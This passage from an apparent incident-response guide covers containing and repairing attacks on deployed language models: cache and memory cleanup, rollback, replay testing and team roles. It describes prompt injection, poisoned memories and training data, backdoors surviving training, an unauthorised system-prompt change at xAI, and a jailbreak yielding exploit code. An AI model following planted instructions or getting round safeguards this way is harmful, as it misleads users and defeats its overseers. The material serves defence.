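Clearing this cache does not remove an attack, because the cached numbers depend only on the model and the text in the prompt. If the poisoned passage is still in the prompt, the model will compute the same numbers again. If the application has removed the passage, the new prompt differs from the old one from that point on, so the model won't reuse the numbers cached for the passage or the text after it.

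Clearing the cache costs little. If it held 1,000 different prompt openings of 8,000 tokens each, the model would have to process eight million tokens again, which would cost 24 dollars at the earlier assumed price of three dollars per million. The first replies after clearing would also be slower.

Clearing the key-value cache does help in two situations. The first is when a system stores keys and values separately for each document and looks them up by the document's name. If someone corrects a document but keeps its name, the system may continue to use keys and values computed from the old text. The second is when a fault may have exposed one customer's cached data to another, in which case responders should also clear the cache. A deployer usually can't clear a provider's cache, so it has to ask the provider to do it or wait for the entries to expire.

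### Copies outside the system

Some saved outputs leave the application as emails, tickets or code changes. To find them later, responders need the provenance record to include the email's message number, the ticket number or the code change's identifier.

An administrator can often delete an email from colleagues' mailboxes, but not from outsiders'. In the example, the three recipients need to know that the bank account number was false, and whether anyone has already paid into it. A phone call is better than another email, because a second email about changed bank details looks like fraud. Any written correction should leave out the attacker's instruction, because the recipient's own assistant may read it.

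The six support tickets are easier to correct, but the ticketing system may have emailed their contents to customers or copied them to other databases, and staff may have acted on them. Responders should add a visible correction instead of silently changing the text, so that anyone who relied on a ticket can see what was wrong.

Developers can undo a merged code change with a new change that reverses it. The original change stays in the project's history, and later code may depend on it. If the company has already released the software, customers will keep using the false invoice template until they install an update. Anyone who received an invoice made from the template also needs a correction.

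If the organisation keeps conversation logs for training, responders can use the session identifiers to exclude the 40 original sessions and the nine later ones from future training data, while keeping their logs as evidence. If the organisation has already trained a model on these logs, deleting them won't change that model, so the organisation may have to retrain it or return to an earlier version.

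### Selective deletion, snapshots and full resets

Responders can sometimes restore a snapshot from before the attack or erase the memory completely instead of tracing every entry. Suppose the memory in the price-list example holds 50,000 entries and gains 400 a day, and the last clean snapshot is ten days old. The times in the table are estimates.

| Method | Labour | Legitimate memories lost | Poison that may remain in memory |
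|---|---|---|---|
| Selective deletion | Tracing, plus an hour to review 12 entries | At most 12 | Any entry that the trace or the reviewer missed |
| Restoring a snapshot | One or two hours, including checks | Nearly 4,000 | None if the snapshot predates the attack |
| Full reset | Minutes | Nearly 50,000 | None |

Selective deletion preserves the most data, but it depends on responders finding every poisoned entry. If there are 12 poisoned entries and responders have an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each one, they have about a 54 per cent chance of finding them all.

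Restoring the memory requires a clean snapshot, which responders may have trouble identifying. If they erase or restore the memory before quarantining the price list, the next session that reads the list may write the instruction back. None of the three methods removes the 25 saved outputs.

A partial reset could make matters worse if responders erase many old entries but miss the poisoned ones, because fewer legitimate records would be left to retrieve instead. In the MIMIC-III results by Dong and colleagues, the attack was more than twice as successful with 25 harmless queries as with 100, which suggests that the number of legitimate records can matter.

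Responders can combine methods by restoring the snapshot and then adding back the newer entries from sessions that never touched a suspect item. This would recover most of the 4,000 entries. It requires good provenance records, but if responders leave out every entry of uncertain origin, gaps in the records do less damage than they would with selective deletion, which would keep those entries.

The choice between these methods should depend on how valuable the memory is and how much harm a missed entry could do. A shopping assistant that remembers clothing sizes can start again with little loss. For an assistant with years of case notes, selective deletion or a combined restoration is worth the extra work. If an agent can transfer money and its provenance records are poor, its operator should restore a snapshot or do a full reset, even though legitimate memories will be lost. The loss is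 smaller if each user has a separate memory.

### Deleting the poison while keeping the evidence

Once responders have copied a poisoned memory to separate storage, they can delete the live version without losing the evidence. Quarantine alone is enough for the first few hours, but a later software change could make quarantined items searchable again.

The model must not have access to the evidence store. Many companies let their assistants search internal wikis and ticketing systems, where staff also write incident reports. If someone pastes the attacker's instruction into a report, the assistant may retrieve and follow it. Reports should instead describe the instruction and link to the copy in the evidence store.

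Restoring an old backup can also bring back deleted entries. Removing an entry from every backup is often impractical, and it would damage the evidence. Responders can instead keep a list of the deleted entries' identifiers and use it to delete those entries again whenever someone restores a backup. In the example, those entries would include the price list, its passages, and the memories and outputs that reviewers found harmful.

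Privacy law can conflict with keeping a snapshot. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, with an exception for data that an organisation needs for legal claims. That exception doesn't justify keeping a full copy of everyone's memories indefinitely when only 12 entries were suspect. Once responders have established the scope, they can keep the relevant entries and their provenance records, encrypt them, restrict access and set a deletion date. The organisation's lawyers should decide how long to keep them and should approve the deletion of the wider snapshot in advance.

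## Changing or withdrawing the model and testing the repair

A cleanup leaves the model as susceptible as before, so the same text will work again if the attacker finds another way to deliver it. Responders can also change the model's instructions, settings or weights, replace the model, or withdraw it from service. The table lists these options in rough order of effort. Its times are estimates and exclude testing.

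| Change | What it can repair | Time | What may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | A harmful, careless or missing instruction | Minutes | Replies to ordinary requests |
| Change a setting | Attacks that depend on chance or on very long conversations | Minutes | Varied replies, long tasks |
| Return to an earlier version | A weakness that arrived with an update | Minutes, if the old version is still available | Recent features; old weaknesses return |
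| Switch to another model | An attack that works on one model and not on another | Minutes with a tested substitute, otherwise days or weeks | Reply formats, prompts, tools |
| Fine-tune against the attack | The model's tendency to follow a known kind of attack | Days to weeks | Unrelated abilities; more refusals |
| Retrain on cleaned data | Behaviour learned from poisoned training data | Days for a small fine-tuned model, months for a large one | Anything that relied on the old model's behaviour |
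| Withdraw the service | Nothing, but it stops further harm through the service | Minutes to hours | Everything that depends on it |

### Editing the system prompt

An edited system prompt takes effect at the next request, because the application rebuilds the context for each one. Editing fully fixes the problem if the prompt itself caused it, for example through a rule to carry out any instructions found in attached files. Adding a defensive rule is less dependable. In the concert-ticket tests by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, such a rule stopped every indirect attack on one model and none on another.

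Rewording a prompt without changing what it permits will probably achieve little. *TRAP* (2025) tested an attack on agents that read images, using several wordings of each agent's system prompt. Across three models, no rewording changed the attack's success rate by more than four percentage points. The rewordings weren't meant as defences, so the result doesn't show that a rule written to block the attack would also fail.

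The main risk of an edit is that it changes replies to harmless requests. If a shop's assistant leaked card details and responders tell it never to discuss payments, it will also stop answering questions about refunds. Replies may also be slower at first, because the provider can't reuse cached work for a prompt whose opening has changed. Some newer models avoid this delay. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 accepts a new system instruction mid-conversation, so an application can add an emergency rule without changing the earlier text.

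#### The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. An insider apparently caused this, rather than an outside attacker, but the case shows that a few lines in a system prompt can affect every user at once.

xAI explained the incident in a statement that VentureBeat reprinted in *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change circumvented xAI's review process. The problem lasted a few hours, as heise online reported in *Manipulation of the system prompt*, and xAI did not explain how anyone had been able to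 make the change unnoticed. It was also not the first such episode. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions one from February, when Grok briefly censored some sources and xAI again blamed an unauthorised change.

xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

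Only the second remedy addresses the cause, provided that software enforces it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend approval workflows and separation of duties against insiders who make unsafe changes. Here, that would mean the person who writes a prompt can't also release it. Publishing the official prompt helps outsiders criticise it, but they can't tell whether the running system uses the same text. A small program could check this every minute by comparing hashes of the live and approved prompts. Such a check might have raised an alarm at 3:16, instead of leaving users to notice the strange replies.

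### Changing the model's settings

CoSAI recommends reducing the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, as a containment measure for a basic language model, alongside input validation and content filtering, but reports no tests of it. The model gives every possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the application chooses it with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. Lowering T raises the probability of the tokens that were already most likely. As T approaches zero, the model nearly always picks the top one.

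Lowering the temperature makes the output more predictable but not necessarily safer. Suppose an attack comes down to a single choice between refusing and complying. If the model complies 10 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, it complies about 1 per cent of the time at 0.5 and almost never near zero. But if it complies 60 per cent of the time at 1, it complies about 69 per cent of the time at 0.5 and nearly always near zero.

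Measurements of temperature's effect are mixed, as this reasoning predicts. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested four ways of generating jailbreaks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Raising the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed attack success by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. Some of the tests used only ten prompts, so a single prompt could shift a result by ten points. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), one attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 20 per cent at 1, so a lower temperature would have helped a great deal against it. Another attack in the same tests showed no clear pattern.

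An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) put plain harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. With one attempt per request, 16 per cent succeeded at temperature 0 and 12 per cent at 0.7 or 1. With 1,000 attempts per request, the rate reached 71 per cent at the most successful temperature. A low temperature may therefore hinder an attacker who resends the same prompt, because the reply hardly changes, but it does little against one who rewrites the prompt each time.

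Some recent models no longer let applications change the temperature. Anthropic returns an error if an application sends Claude Opus 4.7 or Opus 5 any temperature other than the default. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, instead ignores the setting for Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7* (2026). A responder who lowered the temperature there would get no error message to show that the change had no effect.

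Responders who can change the temperature should replay the attack at both the old and new values before relying on the change. Other settings have a clearer purpose. For example, limiting the number of turns in a session interrupts attacks that build up gradually, such as Crescendo, but it also cuts off users with long tasks.

### Returning to an earlier version

Rollback suits a weakness introduced by a recent change, such as an update after which the model began following instructions in email signatures. An organisation that runs its own model can roll back in minutes if it has kept the old weights. These take little storage, since an 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up only 16 gigabytes.

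A deployer can use only the model versions that the provider still offers. Claude Opus 4.7 became available on Amazon's cloud service in April 2026, and AWS promises on its *Claude Opus 4.7* page to keep it until at least April 2027. Deployers also need to request a fixed version by name. If they use a general name that always points to the newest model, they may not notice an update and may have no record of which version to return to.

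An older version may have the same weakness, particularly if the attack is prompt injection, which exploits how all current models read text. It also lacks any protection the provider has added since. Responders should replay the attack on the old version before restoring it. They should also restore the prompt, guard thresholds and tool descriptions that went with it, since developers may have adjusted these for the newer model.

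### Switching to another model

Models can differ widely in their response to the same attack. The instruction hidden in a concert review worked on two of the seven models that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested, so switching from either of those two to any of the other five would have stopped it.

The change may be a single line of code, but the application around it often depends on details of the old model. Anthropic's guide lists several for customers moving from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5:

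- Opus 5 reasons before answering by default, and this reasoning comes first in the reply. Code that treats the first part of the reply as the answer will fail.
- The reasoning counts towards the length limit and the bill, so a limit that suited the old model may cut answers short.
- Instructions to check its work, which helped earlier models, make Opus 5 check excessively.
- Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages doesn't work with Opus 5.

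Such failures also happen to experienced developers. After Opus 4.7 was released, the coding tool Cursor kept sending a temperature setting that the model no longer accepted, so requests through Amazon's service failed. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, Cursor's staff confirmed the bug but could not give a date for a fix. During an attack, a delay like that would force a deployer to either keep using the vulnerable model or switch to one that didn't work. Deployers can avoid this by choosing a substitute in advance and regularly running their normal tests on it.

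### Fine-tuning against the attack

Developers can fine-tune the model on examples of the attack paired with the right response. If an attacker hides an instruction in an invoice, the model should usually ignore the instruction and process the invoice. If it were trained to refuse instead, an attacker could block any invoice by adding a line of text. The training examples should also include many ordinary tasks, or the model may lose other abilities and start refusing harmless requests.

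Fine-tuning leaves most of what the model knows in place. O'Brien, Ee and Williams point out in *Deployment Corrections* (2023) that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training models on people's judgements of their replies, steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not remove the underlying capability. A differently worded prompt may still produce those outputs.

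Retraining a separate guard model is usually quicker and easier to reverse than fine-tuning the main model, since it doesn't change the main model's replies. Fine-tuning makes more sense when reworded attacks keep exploiting the same weakness. Many deployers can't fine-tune the main model because the provider controls the weights, so they have to report the attack to the provider and wait for a fix.

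### Retraining on cleaned data

Retraining is necessary when the attacker's material entered the training data. Suppose a company fine-tunes its assistant every month on customer conversations and discovers in July that an attacker planted conversations in the April data. Fine-tuning the July model on clean examples may not be enough, because backdoors can survive further training. The company should go back to the March weights, remove the attacker's conversations from the later data, and retrain from April onwards.

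Retraining takes days if the company has kept the March weights and a list of the conversations used each month. If the poison entered the original training of a large model, the provider would have to repeat months of work. CoSAI advises organisations to retrain from a trusted baseline and then test the new model for robustness, bias and performance before it goes into full service.

### Graded restrictions and full withdrawal

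Withdrawing the service stops every attack that runs through it, but it also harms every user. *Deployment Corrections* was an early attempt to set out what a provider could do short of that. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, noted in 2023 that very little had appeared in public on responding to dangerous models after release. They drew many of their measures from an earlier paper on evaluating models for extreme risks, and arranged them in five groups:

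1. restrictions on particular users
2. limits on how often people can use the model
3. restrictions on what the model can do, such as output filtering
4. restrictions on what people may use it for
5. shutdown

Providers can combine these measures. In one of the framework's examples, someone uses a model to help design a dangerous pathogen. The provider limits the model to approved customers whose work is critical to safety, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. Shutdown can also range from taking the model off the market to destroying its data, and it may include older versions if the provider can't tell whether they share the fault.

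The framework also describes a hypothetical case in which prompt injection leads to full withdrawal. Attackers use a leaked model to write injections faster than a provider can block them, and the provider's own model starts giving out dangerous biological information. The provider considers keeping approved customers online but decides the attackers could break into those accounts. It withdraws the model, moves critical customers to weaker systems or human operators, and uses a copy of the leaked model to train better detection before restoring the service.

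A model becomes harder to withdraw the longer it has been in use. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before other businesses depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a widely used model could break customers' applications and, in some industries, cause deaths. They were writing about catastrophic risks from the most capable models, but the same reasoning applies to a company withdrawing an office assistant.

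Later work built on the framework. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) described the restrictions as a spectrum and added that developers need thresholds for using them. Tech Policy Press (2024) found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still lacked detailed plans for responding to incidents after release. It also noted that these tools barely work once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can keep running a copy.

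#### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 after the US government restricted its use over a discovered weakness. Anthropic had released it on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

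According to Anthropic, the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. These accounts come from a company that opposed the decision, and it said the government's letter had not given specific details of the concern.

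Even an immediate withdrawal took several hours. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a short prompt about once a minute, and his log (Willison, 2026) shows that his access ended at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours later. The error message directed him to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that remained available.

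Anthropic trained a new guard model instead of retraining Fable 5. By Anthropic's own figures, the guard blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic now sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic reports, judged them extremely strong.

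Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Access through other companies' cloud platforms was to follow.

Anthropic's current practice covers much of the 2023 list, including selected partners, guard models and an older model to fall back on. Opus 5 customers can also have some refused requests automatically rerun on another model. After the suspension, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much capability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It has not published response times for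 the other classes.

### Replaying the attack

Before returning a repaired system to service, responders need evidence that the attack no longer works. CoSAI lists attempts to reproduce the attack, penetration testing and exercises in which a team plays the attacker. A replay test can follow these steps:

1. Set up a copy of the system with the original prompt, documents and settings, and replace the live tools with dummies that record each call.
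2. Replay the attack on the unrepaired version to find out how often it succeeds. If it never does, the test can't show that the repair worked.
3. Apply the repair and replay the attack many times, each time in a new session.
4. Repeat this with variants: reworded and translated versions, the same instruction in an email instead of a web page, and versions spread over several turns.

Responders also need a reliable way to tell whether an attack has succeeded. If the attack made an assistant email a contract to an outsider, a program can check the recorded calls for any outside address. Harmful text is harder to judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used two methods to score attacks written in less widely used languages. The success rate was 96.0 per cent when any reply without certain key words counted as a success, but 2.7 per cent when a language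 model scored the replies using detailed instructions.

A judging model can also give different verdicts on the same reply. Monteuuis and colleagues asked a judge for ten verdicts on each reply and counted an attack as successful only if all ten were "harmful". Crescendo succeeded 86 per cent of the time with the judge's temperature at 0, but only 32 per cent at a temperature of 1, because the judge's verdicts on borderline replies varied. Responders should set the judge's temperature to 0 where they can and have a person read the borderline cases.

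Requiring ten harmful verdicts suits researchers who want to know whether an attack works reliably, but defenders should count a single success, because an attacker can try again. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each unchanged request at a temperature of 0.8. Their language-model judge classified at least one reply as unsafe for half the requests. If they had stopped at the first reply, a refusal could have made some of these requests look safe.

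### How many clean replays are enough

Suppose the repaired system withstands *n* replays in a row. If the attack really succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

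p ≈ 3 / n

An attack that fails in all 300 replays could still have a success rate of about 1 per cent, by the rule of three.

| Clean replays | Upper bound on the success rate | Successes this would allow in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10 |

The attack's true success rate may be far below 1 per cent, or even zero. But a rate of 1 per cent would be serious if the attacker could retry freely, because 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If one of the 300 replays succeeds, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 per cent and responders know that the repair is incomplete.

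Replays are cheap enough to run in large numbers. If each uses 8,000 tokens of context, at the price assumed earlier of $3 per million tokens, 300 replays cost about $7 in input and 3,000 cost $72. An agent that calls the model ten times per task would cost ten times as much, which is still little compared with the cost of a second incident.

The rule requires independent trials. If the model runs at temperature 0, replaying one prompt 300 times produces nearly identical replies, which amount to little more than one trial. The replays also need separate conversations, because an early refusal may influence later replies.

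If testers replay 30 variants ten times each without a success, the 1 per cent bound applies to their average success rate. Any single variant has had only ten trials and could still succeed about a quarter of the time.

The rule applies only to the attack that the testers replayed. A rewritten attack has its own success rate, which no number of replays of the original can measure. For example, a repair that blocks one web address may pass 3,000 replays using that address and fail at the first attempt with a different one.

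Responders can learn something about how well a repair withstands reworded attacks by giving skilled testers a fixed time, perhaps two days, to defeat it with any wording they like. Their failure indicates how much effort an attacker might need, but not how likely an attack is to succeed. A repair that removes the harmful action, such as code that refuses all outside email addresses, requires much less guesswork about wording.

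### Checking that ordinary work still succeeds

A repair can stop an attack by making the system useless, so responders also have to test for regressions, meaning tasks that worked before the change and now fail. They can run saved ordinary tasks, with private details removed, through both the old and new versions. These should include harmless tasks that resemble the attack. After a prompt injection through invoices, for instance, they should include many normal invoices with payment instructions.

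Outputs vary from run to run, so some tasks will change result by chance. Running the old version twice shows how many. Suppose 30 of 1,000 tasks change result between the two runs of the old version, but 80 change between the old version and the new one. The repair probably caused the extra 50 changes, and someone should read the changed outputs to see whether they are failures or improvements.

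The rule of three applies here too. If 300 ordinary tasks produce no wrongful refusals, the true rate could still be 1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 wrongful refusals a day for a service with a million daily requests. Responders should also rerun earlier attacks, because a new version may reopen a weakness that a previous repair closed.

### Restoring the service in steps

CoSAI recommends a phased return with set criteria, approvals and closer monitoring, but leaves the phases to each organisation. For an email assistant, they might be:

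1. Staff use the repaired assistant with test accounts.
2. Five per cent of customers get it back, and it can read and summarise email but not send any.
3. All customers get these functions, and the assistant can also draft replies that the user must approve.
4. The assistant sends email by itself again.

This order restores the least dangerous functions first, so a failed repair does less damage. Before each step, responders should decide which results would make them reverse it. One email to an address the user never mentioned might be enough to disable sending immediately, while a rise in refusals might justify pausing for a day. Responders must keep the previous safe configuration ready to restore throughout.

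When only a few customers are back online, closer monitoring is good at revealing broken functions, which affect many users, but poor at showing whether the attack still works. Suppose the attack used to reach 20 of an assistant's 1,000 daily sessions. With 5 per cent of customers back online, it would reach about one session a day, so it would take a month to collect 30 cases. A first week with few or no detected attacks is therefore weak evidence that the repair works, and most of the assurance has to come from the replay tests.

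Responders can test the repair by sending harmless versions of the attack through the live system, addressed to accounts they control. They should also keep the extra logging on after full service resumes, because a poisoned memory or document that the cleanup missed may have no visible effect for months.

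## Dividing the work among teams, providers and deployers

Most responses involve several teams, and the provider as well if the model is hosted, because knowledge and permissions are split among them. A security analyst can usually suspend an account but may not know whether changing the system prompt will stop refunds from working. The developer who knows may not be allowed to delete customer records. The table shows a likely division of the work. In the table, a data owner is the department in charge of a collection of data, such as human resources for personnel files.

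| Response | Who carries it out | Whose help or approval they need | What only the provider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating sessions, accounts and tools | Security operations, or application developers if there is no ready-made switch | The manager of the service that loses a function | Disable a connection for all its customers at once |
| Filtering | Security operations for text rules, machine-learning engineers for guard models | Application developers, who put the filter in place | Retrain its own guards |
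| Cleaning up stored material | Application developers, with data owners judging what is genuine | Legal staff for deletions, communications staff for corrections sent to outsiders | Clear its own caches |
| Changing or withdrawing the model | Application developers for prompts and versions, machine-learning engineers for weights the organisation holds | The incident commander and legal staff | Retrain a hosted model, or keep an old version available |

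Some attacks are the responsibility of more than one team. *Expect the unexpected*, a Google presentation by Kumakaw, separates cybersecurity incidents, which affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from AI incidents, which concern the model's output and logic. An injection that makes a shop's chatbot insult customers and reveal their orders is both. If the security team handles the first kind and a content team the second, each may assume that the other is dealing with the attack. One person should therefore be responsible for the incident from the first report.

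### Taking a model offline under CoSAI's matrix

A responsibility matrix lists activities against roles and marks each role's part in an activity with a letter: R (responsible) for doing the work, A (accountable) for having the final say, C (consulted) for giving advice, and I (informed) for being told what is happening. CoSAI's example has five activities and four roles. For taking a model offline, the incident commander is accountable, the AI engineer is responsible, legal and compliance staff are consulted, and communications staff are informed.

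Suppose an engineer finds that an agent's altered configuration is making it send out customer records. The commander asks a lawyer whether a shutdown would breach any contracts, then makes the final decision, even if the engineer and the lawyer disagree. The engineer shuts the agent down, and communications staff prepare to answer customers. The commander doesn't need to know the most about the model. Microsoft describes the commander's job as combining what the experts report.

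Who has authority depends on the activity. For public statements, CoSAI makes legal staff accountable and communications staff responsible, and the commander only gives advice. The AI engineer is both accountable and responsible for the technical investigation.

The example has no column for security operations, application developers, data owners or the provider. A deployer that uses a hosted model can't take the model offline. It can only disconnect its own application, and a developer would probably do that. CoSAI also sets no time limit for consulting the lawyer, so an organisation has to decide whether the engineer may act if the lawyer can't be reached.

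In a second CoSAI matrix, which covers maintaining playbooks, two of the eight tasks have nobody accountable for them, and version control has nobody responsible for doing it. An organisation that copies this matrix should fill those gaps, or its responders may follow a playbook for a tool that developers have already replaced.

### Handovers and decisions made in advance

Each handover adds a delay. The times below are estimates, and the last column lists what an organisation can authorise or prepare before an attack.

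| Handover to | Possible delay | What to settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | 5 to 15 minutes | Analysts may suspend sessions and accounts and block documents from retrieval |
| Application developer | 15 minutes to an hour | Analysts have switches for disabling tools |
| Machine-learning engineer | 30 minutes to several hours | The engineer on call may return to a named, tested version |
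| Data owner | Hours, or until the next working day | Responders may quarantine suspect items, but the owner approves deletion |
| Legal staff | 30 minutes to a day | Written conditions for a shutdown, and rules for keeping evidence |
| Communications staff | One to several hours | An approved statement with blanks for the details |
| Provider | Hours to weeks | A named security contact and a tested substitute model |

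Suppose an analyst notices at two in the morning that an email agent is sending ten customer records a minute to an outsider. Reaching the commander takes 10 minutes, the engineer 20 and the lawyer 30. If the calls are made one after another, they take an hour and the agent sends 600 records. If the commander calls the engineer while a colleague calls the lawyer, they take 40 minutes and the agent sends 400. Both delays exceed OWASP's example target of 15 minutes for containing a critical incident. An analyst with permission to disable sending could stop the leak in two minutes, after the agent had sent 20 records.

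*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) recommends a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment, and a policy that names who makes decisions during an incident and who is accountable for the response. For the email agent, the plan might allow the analyst on duty to disable sending for up to two hours if the log shows mail going to an unapproved address, and require the analyst to phone the commander immediately. A false alarm would then interrupt automatic email for at most two hours.

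This kind of permission suits actions that are easy to reverse and affect one function. Deleting memories, announcing the cause of an attack and restoring a service are poor candidates, because mistakes are hard to undo and usually do more harm than a short delay. The permission also has to fit the system. For example, an assistant that passes on urgent messages in a hospital needs a manual replacement before an analyst may disable it.

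A long response also involves handovers between shifts. Microsoft aims to reduce active harm within the first hour, extend the measures to related cases over the next 24 hours, and then fix the source of the problem, which takes longer. It recommends scheduled breaks and structured handovers, partly because reading abusive or violent output for days exhausts people and harms their judgement. The handover note should list every function that responders have disabled and who may turn it back on.

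### OWASP's team and Japan's framework

OWASP adds nine AI roles to ten conventional ones, such as forensic analyst and network engineer. Among the AI roles, a prompt-injection analyst reproduces the attack and works out its scope, a data scientist measures changes in the model's outputs, and an AI red-team lead tests whether the repair worked. A model governance lead decides whether to roll the model back or shut it down.

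This last role conflicts with CoSAI's matrix, under which the incident commander decides whether to take a model offline. OWASP's own appendix drops two of the nine roles and describes the governance lead's job without mentioning this decision. An organisation that uses both guides has to choose one person to make it. The commander is the better choice during an attack because a shutdown also affects customers and contracts. The governance lead can advise on which earlier version is safe.

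Few organisations could fill nineteen separate posts. For companies with fewer than 200 employees, OWASP suggests a team of 5 to 7 people, so each would cover about three or four roles unless outsiders took some. Companies with 200 to 2,000 employees would have a team of 8 to 15, with engineers and data scientists taking weekly turns on call for the model. Larger or regulated companies would have several specialised teams and managers in different regions, so that somebody is always at work. OWASP also suggests calling in a core team for every incident and adding specialists only when needed.

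The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response*, published in January 2026, describes the abilities an organisation needs but doesn't set out such a team. It addresses executives, security teams, system administrators and policymakers, and asks the chief AI officer and chief information security officer to lead the preparation. It assesses a system by its observability (how well people can see what it is doing) and its controllability (how precisely they can stop the failing part). Responders who can disable an agent but can't tell which document misled it may have to shut down far more than necessary. Extra analysts won't help if responders can already see the harmful calls but have no way to block them.

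The book ends with a "confirmation flow" for the chief AI officer. Despite its name, this is not a chain of approvals for use during an attack. It asks the officer five questions:

1. Do you understand how AI risks affect the business?
2. Do you recognise the need to monitor and control AI?
3. Do you understand the value of responding across organisations and the supply chain?
4. Do you recognise the need to allocate resources?
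5. Have you envisioned a response arrangement that suits your own operations and supply chain?

The flow refers the officer to a part of the book for each "no", and five "yes" answers lead to full consideration of adopting the framework. An officer whose organisation has no switch for disabling an agent can still answer "yes" to every question, so the flow is a reading guide for executives and can't establish that a team is ready.

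The two publications also differ on how much of the work people should do. OWASP assigns the decisions to staff. The AI Safety Institute describes an "AI as an Incident Judge", which would infer the cause of an incident and choose the smallest part of the system to stop. This could remove several handovers, but the institute presents it as a future design and reports no tests. The judge would have to read logs containing the attacker's text, which could mislead it, as planted text misled the forensic tools tested by Breitinger and colleagues. An organisation that tries this should initially limit the software to reversible actions.

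### What a deployer can't do with a hosted model

CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness and safety training, standard guardrails and the servers that run the model. Deployers are responsible for prompts and context, application filters, legal compliance and detecting incidents. Prompt injection involves both, because the provider trains the model to resist it and the deployer decides which emails and web pages the model reads.

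During an attack, a deployer with a hosted model faces three limits:

- **It can't inspect the weights.** An organisation that runs its own model can compare a hash of the weights with the original to detect tampering. A deployer with a hosted model can only observe how the model behaves. OWASP suggests regularly sending the same test inputs and looking for changes in the answers, though an ordinary update can cause changes too.
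- **It can't retrain the underlying model.** Even if the provider offers fine-tuning, only the provider can remove poisoned data from the original training, so the deployer has to wait or switch to another model.
- **It can't control when a version disappears.** When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5, its customers had no say in the decision. A deployer also can't make a provider withdraw a vulnerable version, though it can stop using it.

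If the provider may be compromised, OWASP advises the deployer to replace its access keys, suspend or limit its calls to the model, and recheck the outputs from the affected period. The deployer should also ask the provider for a report on the cause and the repair. This request is enforceable only if the contract covers notice of breaches, response times and audit rights. When a deployer reports an attack, the provider will usually need the time, model version, request identifiers and prompt, with personal data removed where possible.

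The AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical case in which such arrangements are missing. An attacker hides an instruction in a company's help pages, and its call-centre assistant starts telling customers that all returns are free. The model's developer says the model was working normally, and the firm that fine-tuned it finds nothing unusual in its logs. Nobody has a record of the help pages the assistant retrieved, so the company can't show where the instruction came from and stops using the assistant. A retrieval log could have identified the source without access to the model's weights.

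Responsibility for the promise itself is a legal question. The institute discusses a United Nations model law on automated contracts, which countries can choose to adopt. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But if the user couldn't reasonably have expected the action, and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it, the other party can't rely on it. An attacker who planted the false returns policy would therefore have a weak claim, while a customer who believed it might have a stronger one.

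### EchoLeak and a repair by the provider

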